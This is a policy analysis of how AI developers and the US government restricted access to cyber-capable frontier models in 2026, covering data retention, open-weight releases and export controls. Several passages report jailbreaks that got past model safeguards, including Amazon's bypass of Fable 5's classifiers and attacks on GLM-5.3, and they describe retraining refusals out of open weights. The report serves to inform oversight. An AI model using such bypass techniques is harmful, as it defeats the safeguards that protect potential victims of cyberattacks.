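This rule is much narrower than a block on a whole subject. It blocks one known technique, and Anthropic expected it to disrupt only a small number of customers' custom software. A classifier that looks for signs of distillation is less precise, and may also flag a company that wants to train a small, cheap model for a single task, such as sorting insurance claims. Neither measure makes an exception for a rival with good safeguards.

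Rivals lose the most from both measures, whatever Anthropic's motive, because a successful copy threatens Anthropic's sales as well as its control over dangerous abilities. OpenAI was more open about its commercial motive when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

### Thirty days of customer data

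Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June, these agreements covered only older models. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, anyone who wanted a Mythos-class model had to let Anthropic store this data for at least 30 days. The rule did not affect users of Claude's consumer apps, where Anthropic already kept conversations.

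Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A spy might also spread an operation over many conversations that each look harmless. Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety and not to train models on it. By default its staff could not read the conversations, and a log that reviewers could not alter would record any access.

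The stated danger is real, and stored data would help detect it. OpenAI had raised a similar concern about its cyber models in April.

Writing in Stratechery while a US government order had both models offline, Thompson argued that records of real work are the most powerful means of improving a model. Anthropic had not given the data it stored to a third party or set up any other barrier to using it later. Thompson thought that if customers accepted the new rule, Anthropic would eventually find the data too valuable not to train on.

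Many customers did not accept the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Microsoft sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service but also competes with Anthropic in business software. Such a competitor has an extra reason to object, because the stored prompts could reveal what its engineers are building. The rule therefore puts more pressure on competitors than on most other customers, even though it applies to both.

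Independent testers lost access too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5. The test depends on keeping its questions secret, and the foundation did not want to leave them on someone else's servers.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works. A customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Until this system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

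This counts against Thompson's suspicion, because a company that mainly wanted its customers' data would be unlikely to design a system that leaves the data with them. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud are further protected. AWS documentation from after the November release of Fable 5.2 indicates that Amazon does not currently support sharing their content with model providers. Anthropic also denied that it had wanted the data for training, and promised never to train on business data without explicit permission.

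However, Anthropic had a commercial reason to back down. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which was also designed to monitor use without keeping customers' prompts, and Anthropic risked losing regulated customers to OpenAI. We therefore can't infer from the retreat what Anthropic would have done with the data if customers had put up with the original rule.

It shows that a narrower rule could work. Much of the safety benefit comes from comparing requests over time, and Anthropic doesn't need to hold the data itself to do that. The temporary exemption is harder to reconcile with the original argument. Anthropic maintained that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, yet it let some customers go without storage before the replacement was ready. These customers are known companies, and the real-time classifiers still check their requests,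 so the added risk may be small. But Anthropic had also cited the theft of companies' logins, and a trusted bank's login is particularly useful to a thief.

The 30-day rule remained the default in November, when Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2. Under its updated *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers the temporary exemption only to eligible organisations, for their own internal use, and may withdraw it. Anthropic designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. A small clinic with equally sensitive records can ask for the exemption, but it has far less power to negotiate if Anthropic refuses.

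## What choices remain for developers who publish model weights?

Most of the access rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google enforce stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run a copy anonymously, leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copy.

A licence still limits what law-abiding companies can do with published weights, and hardware requirements keep most people from running the largest models at home. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model in early December. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so many of its users will go through a hosting company, which can check identities and watch for abuse if it chooses to. Criminals will look for a host that doesn't, or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

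The choices that matter most come before publication. A developer can wait, leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what a hostile user could do with the weights, or publish a model weaker than its best.

### Two weeks of waiting

The Chinese company Z.ai chose to wait, announcing GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but not publishing the weights until 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

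Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Their employer, Anthropic, loses customers to cheap open models and so has an interest in this result, but AISI, which sells no models, had also found it easy to get past the protections of other recent open-weight models.

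Z.ai's two-week delay is also close to normal. In July, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, planned to wait 11 days between launching the hosted version of Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. Any developer can benefit from a short period of exclusive sales, so the length of the delay reveals little about Z.ai's motive.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the dangerous skill itself. It opened the hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the earlier model, K3, kept getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement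 learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test of exploit development. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has to make the program run the attacker's code with standard defences switched on. Moonshot's figures for the two versions of K3.1 Pro are based on three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

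| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to a thief who has to get into one particular bank through one particular flaw, but it would barely slow down someone willing to rob any company that hasn't installed its updates. The removal also reversed only about a sixth of the model's gains since K3. Most of the improvement evidently didn't come from the material Moonshot removed, but probably from better coding and more persistence on long tasks. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview.

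Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since developers rarely reveal how a model would have scored without a safety measure. But nobody outside the company can check what it removed, because it did not publish the training data.

The test also leaves out a lot of what an attacker does, such as finding an unknown flaw or moving through a company's network. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. It refused nothing, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

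These results weaken Moonshot's justification, which compared how capable the models were but not how freely a criminal could use them. The company did not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That may well be true, but the public versions of those models had classifiers and account monitoring, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

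### How long does the removal last?

The best evidence that removal of dangerous knowledge can last comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help with biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. They tried to restore the knowledge afterward by training the models on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had only learned to refuse, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

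I would expect less from Moonshot's version for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before pretraining, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. K3.1 Pro is also hundreds of times larger than the models in that study. Finally, a dangerous fact about a virus is hard to work out from ordinary biology, but a good programmer can often work out how to break a piece of software by reading its manual, which an AI agent with internet access can look up.

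Moonshot's two scores also measure the model as Moonshot trained it. A criminal group could train the model further on security exercises, so the relevant score for an open release is the one after such training.

OpenAI tried to estimate such a figure before it published its two open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's High threshold. This test is more useful than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, though a developer can only guess how much effort future attackers will make. Attackers may also have better training methods a year later, when the weights will still be available.

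### Why publish the weights anyway?

Open weights help defenders whom a vendor would turn away. Anthropic's access rules bar independent researchers from using Mythos to write exploits for test attacks, however skilled they are. With an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro, they need nobody's approval. A bank can also use open weights to check its payment software without sending the code to another company, and can keep using the same model after the developer retires or changes the hosted version.

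Publishing weights also makes outside scrutiny easier. Some safety research requires access to a model's internal workings, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. This scrutiny is still limited by how much developers disclose about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined disclosed this data fully enough to meet the usual definition of open source.

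Open models can also cost much less to use. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro did tasks for $0.28 each that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that such competition will destroy closed developers' profit margins. Lower prices help customers, including small companies that could not otherwise afford to check their software, but they also help thieves.

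Mozilla makes the broader argument that a few companies shouldn't control the main way people use AI, as Microsoft once threatened to control access to the web. One of its examples is a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities who provided them. The argument seems right for small models. At the frontier, openness spreads power less evenly, because users of K3.1 Pro can modify the model but still depend on Moonshot, or another company with enormous computing resources, to build the next one.

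The strongest reason against publishing weights is that the decision is permanent. Moonshot can fix its next model, but people who want the old one will keep it. Permanence would matter less if attackers and defenders benefited equally. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. But a defender has to find and repair many flaws, while an attacker may need only one that a company has neglected.

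For hacking, the case for publishing a model's weights is therefore stronger once defenders have had time to prepare for what the model can do. The case is weaker for biological weapons, because a fix may never arrive.

### The marginal-risk test

Comparing an open model with no AI at all would make almost any release look dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed asking what the open model adds to the risk that already exists. Their test has six steps:

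1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, for instance from search engines, closed models or human experts.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They found that most studies available at the time skipped some of the test's steps, so there was too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added.

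Suppose a thief wants to break into a bank through a flaw in its software. Closed models can write the exploit before open models can, and vetted defenders with access to the closed models use that time to repair flaws. If, for illustration, they repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, the share still unrepaired when the thief gets an equally capable open model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

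| How far open models are behind | Where the figure comes from | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Upper end of AISI's range for most of 2025 | 10% |
| 7 months | Upper end of AISI's range in July 2026 | 20% |
| 5 months | From Mythos 5's launch to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights | 31% |
| 4 months | Lower end of AISI's range in July 2026 | 40% |

If the gap is four months instead of ten, the thief finds four times as many unfixed flaws. So a release that added little risk in 2025 could add a lot in 2026, even if defenders worked at the same speed.

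How far open-weight models currently trail closed ones depends on the ability measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's combined hacking scale. AISI's December results suggest that its range of four to seven months has roughly held. The gap is smaller on general ability. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Raschka finds that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December. Raschka counts from the public release of closed models, so the gap to developers' unreleased models is larger.

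A narrower gap can also support the opposite answer, because the thief has better alternatives. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model had already scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so the released K3.1 Pro added nothing on that test, though it would have been a huge addition for a thief who otherwise had only K3, which scored 33.3%. The version without the data removal would have raised the best open score by almost five points. Moonshot's removal may therefore have been worth more than its modest effect suggests, although the results on AISI's simulated networks are less reassuring, because K3.1 Pro set a new high for open models there.

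If several developers publish similar models within a few weeks, each can correctly say that its own release made little difference, even though the thief is much better off than before the first release. A government worried about the total risk should therefore apply the marginal-risk test to all the releases together rather than to each one separately.

### Why Meta and Alibaba closed their best models

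Meta had more reason than most companies to publish weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. In July 2025, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

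Meta gave the safety reason publicly first, but it also had a commercial one. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was developing a model it could keep closed and sell access to. Once Meta wanted to sell its models, Zuckerberg's argument from 2024 no longer applied. Either reason would have led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed, so we can't infer from the closure which one mattered more.

In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. On 15 October it published a version of Muse Spark itself (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Extra training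 is a weak protection for open weights because users can retrain the model, with tools announced in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The risk assessment matters more because it could in principle have stopped the release.

According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark Open was weaker than Muse Wonder, which it had launched three days earlier. Keeping the newest model closed and opening an older one makes sense for safety because it gives defenders time to prepare. It also lets Meta sell its best model while competing with Chinese companies for developers who want weights. If Meta eventually opens Muse Wonder, knowing whether it waited for safety results or for a better model to sell would help in judging its safety reasons.

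In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights and said that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before the alarm about AI hacking, while publishing many smaller Qwen models. Alibaba sells access to the Max models through its cloud business, which is enough to explain the decision, though keeping the weights private also lets Alibaba monitor users and cut them off.

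Developers can have equally commercial reasons to publish weights. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon rents out the computers that many companies will run Ergo on, so it can earn money from the model without charging for the weights. Ergo was also about six months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Amazon therefore gave away less of a technical lead and probably added less risk, at least judging by general ability.

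Mistral, the French developer, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Open weights are part of the product for a company like Mistral, which sells help with running models on customers' own systems. That service appeals to European companies and governments that don't want to depend on an American provider.

Moonshot had a more immediate business reason to publish its weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, and the company had to stop accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. A closed developer with the same shortage would have to limit access, and could be tempted to call the limit a safety measure.

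## What changed when the US government began deciding on access?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their models. Government researchers tested some models before release, but only because the companies agreed. Then, within two weeks, the Trump administration made Anthropic switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal instrument |
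|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump ordered a scheme for testing advanced models before release | Executive Order 14409, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone | Export-control licence requirement, binding |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations | Government approval, with the controls still in force |
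| 26 June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | None; the government asked |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day | Letter withdrawing the licence requirement |
| 9 July | OpenAI opened Sol to the public | None; OpenAI waited for approval |

### The executive order

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to Tech Policy Press, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

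Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get it early. The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, although news reports often described this as a review before public release. The order therefore also affects early-access lists like Project Glasswing's.

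The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence.

### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they were, including people in the US on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

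Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country.

The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner inside the country the runnable version of a program as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit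 from 23 June makes a similar argument against the directive. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer and sells Anthropic's models, so it had something to lose by reporting the problem.

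Commerce's letter did not explain the danger in any detail, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, agreed with Anthropic. The Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban.

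The government may still have had reason to worry. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5's users from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If one team got past the safeguards and obtained something harmless, another might obtain something dangerous.

Anthropic's answer depends on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. By 30 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic also says Amazon's technique reached only the classifiers' safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

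This evidence makes the ban look unjustified as a response to Amazon's finding. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, but every public model with dangerous skills behind a filter carries that risk. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

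Officials also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

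### How Fable 5 and Sol reached the public

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore it for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials mainly feared that strangers would get around Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic had already vetted the organisations using Mythos 5.

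The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic has published four:

- It will give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
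- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, programmers now face these extra interruptions so that Fable 5 will refuse something a much weaker model would do.

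OpenAI went through a milder version of this. It had shown officials GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and they asked it to start with a small group of customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about these customers' participation. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, describing them as customers the administration had approved.

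OpenAI complied but objected to this process as a long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company expected cooperation to be the fastest way to get to a broad release.

That release came after 13 days. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated Sol while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. Altman said that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved in the approval, and that officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. No law required OpenAI to wait for their approval.

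### Why did OpenAI's cyber model go ahead?

On 22 June, while both of Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its more permissive model for vetted defenders. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI also announced expanded partnerships in Canada, Japan, the EU and elsewhere, at a time when Anthropic could not let any foreigner use its best models. Neither OpenAI nor the White House answered Axios' questions about the difference in treatment.

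One possible explanation is technical. Mythos 5 may have been more dangerous than the CyberGym scores suggest, because CyberGym does not measure exploit writing, where Mythos Preview had a clearer lead over GPT-5.5. Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, was also open to the public. But public access can't explain why Commerce banned Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5's users already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new.

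The political explanation starts with Anthropic's bad relations with the administration. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Axios mentions reports that personality clashes contributed to the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked.

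Hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the government's decisions, though. Two weeks after the ban, the administration limited a model from OpenAI, a company it had no comparable public feud with, and allowed Mythos 5 to return on the same day. Still, it made a request to OpenAI before the model launched, but gave Anthropic an order that took effect immediately. Officials could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a few days while they checked Amazon's report.

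A procedural explanation has more direct evidence. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. Officials had not yet built the testing scheme in Trump's order, so they had no settled procedure for weighing such a report. An "is informed" letter was quick and already available. No similar report about GPT-5.5-Cyber is known to have reached a cabinet member that month.

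Anthropic says it worked with US officials to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so a failure to involve the government does not by itself explain the ban. The most likely account combines the last two explanations. An improvised process would explain why officials acted on Amazon's report, and the feud may explain why they acted so harshly, though the evidence for the feud's role is circumstantial.

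### How vetting works now

The White House completed its testing framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AISI, which has tested many American models.

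Outsiders know little about the framework beyond the outline in the executive order. Semafor reported that it would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

Test results are harder to see than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Customers can't see what the testers found or what the developer changed in response.

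Two think tanks with quite different politics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it in June as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but argues that other developers now comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. It also warns of favouritism, since officials could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner and not the other.

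Companies can still legally refuse, and one ban is not much evidence of how officials would respond. But a developer that has spent heavily on a model may comply rather than risk a ban.

The secrecy hurts small developers most. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the US government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company outside the process can't tell whether its next model will count as covered, so it can't plan a launch around the tests or design safeguards to pass them.

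### What a restriction reveals about motive

The launch of Sol shows how government pressure can make a developer's motives harder to read. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned the government's request but also presented the phased release as a response to uncertainty about what Sol could do, which on its own would suggest a voluntary safety decision. The request explains the restriction much better than OpenAI's own caution does, because Altman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and OpenAI assessed Sol as below its Critical cyber threshold.

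Maintaining good relations with officials has also become a reason for developers to hold models back. They may fear a ban or want goodwill on some other matter. OpenAI had an unusually large matter to discuss, since Altman confirmed in July that the company was in talks about the government taking an equity stake. If the government became a part-owner, it would profit from OpenAI while deciding whether to approve releases by OpenAI and its rivals.

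The resulting restrictions may still protect people, but a developer's restraint after June 2026 is weaker evidence of its own concern than the same restraint before then. Plans made before officials got involved, like the open launch Altman described, are better evidence of how concerned a developer was.

Anthropic, by contrast, fought a restriction that it seemed to have asked for. Sacks, who now co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this point on a podcast. He said Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", which got everyone worried. Sacks conceded that there was some truth in Amodei's warning, but he did not want more restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports his concern that limiting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for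 winning the AI race.

The April warning plausibly made officials quicker to act in June, but that does not mean Anthropic was insincere in April or hypocritical in June. The warning was about Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. On the night of the ban, Anthropic also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", a standard that a secret letter without detailed reasons does not meet.

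Still, it is easy for a company to support a power that nobody has yet used against it in the form it favors. If officials one day block a Claude model under a published law, with evidence that Anthropic can examine, the company's response will show much more about how firmly it supports that power than its complaint about June does.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and government power over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already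 applies a 14-day version to itself.

Most of this concerns how companies develop models rather than who may use them. It would still affect access decisions, because officials would have test results and risk assessments before a release instead of a report from a rival or partner three days after it. The Center for American Progress suggests rules that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Under those rules, Commerce could still have acted overnight in June, but it would have had to show its evidence.

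Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it. Sacks was already making this charge in October 2025, before the plan and before Mythos. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and other White House advisers had themselves come from wealthy technology interests.

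The objection deserves an answer whoever makes it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process that a startup would struggle with. Sacks gave a more specific example in October when he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross that threshold. But Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so a threshold that rises over time would address much of his criticism.

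Fortune (2026) replied to Sacks in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but compliance costs can still keep newcomers out of a thriving industry, which is what critics of regulatory capture fear.

The speed limit is the hardest part of Amodei's plan to explain as regulatory capture. It would most restrict companies whose models can already do a lot of AI research, and Anthropic says it expects to be one of them. A company that wanted only to hold back its rivals would more likely ask for expensive paperwork. However, the limit would also benefit Anthropic by stopping a rival from using a sudden breakthrough to overtake it. Having evaluators inside the company would burden Anthropic relatively little, since it has already begun working with them.

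Large developers can also gain an advantage without a new law, because the White House has shown a testing framework only to the companies taking part. Startups that haven't seen the framework can't object to its terms or ask for changes, as they could with a bill. Sacks, for example, objected to a bill's threshold on startups' behalf and asked Congress to change it.

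## What does a developer gain and lose by restricting access?

A developer that restricts a model gives up sales. Caution is sometimes still profitable, as critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture assume, but whether the gains outweigh the losses may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at hacking. It can sell the model to everyone now, or give it only to selected partners for six months. If the developer considers only its own interests, it should restrict the model when

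C + D + G + L > R + F + U

The left side contains what it gains:

- C is the value of the computing power that a small release leaves free for other customers or for research.
- D is the value of delaying companies that would copy the model.
- G is reputation and political goodwill.
- L is the liability it avoids, for instance if a customer would have used the model in an attack.

The right side contains what it loses:

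- R is the revenue the model would have earned in those six months.
- F is feedback, the usage data that helps improve the next model.
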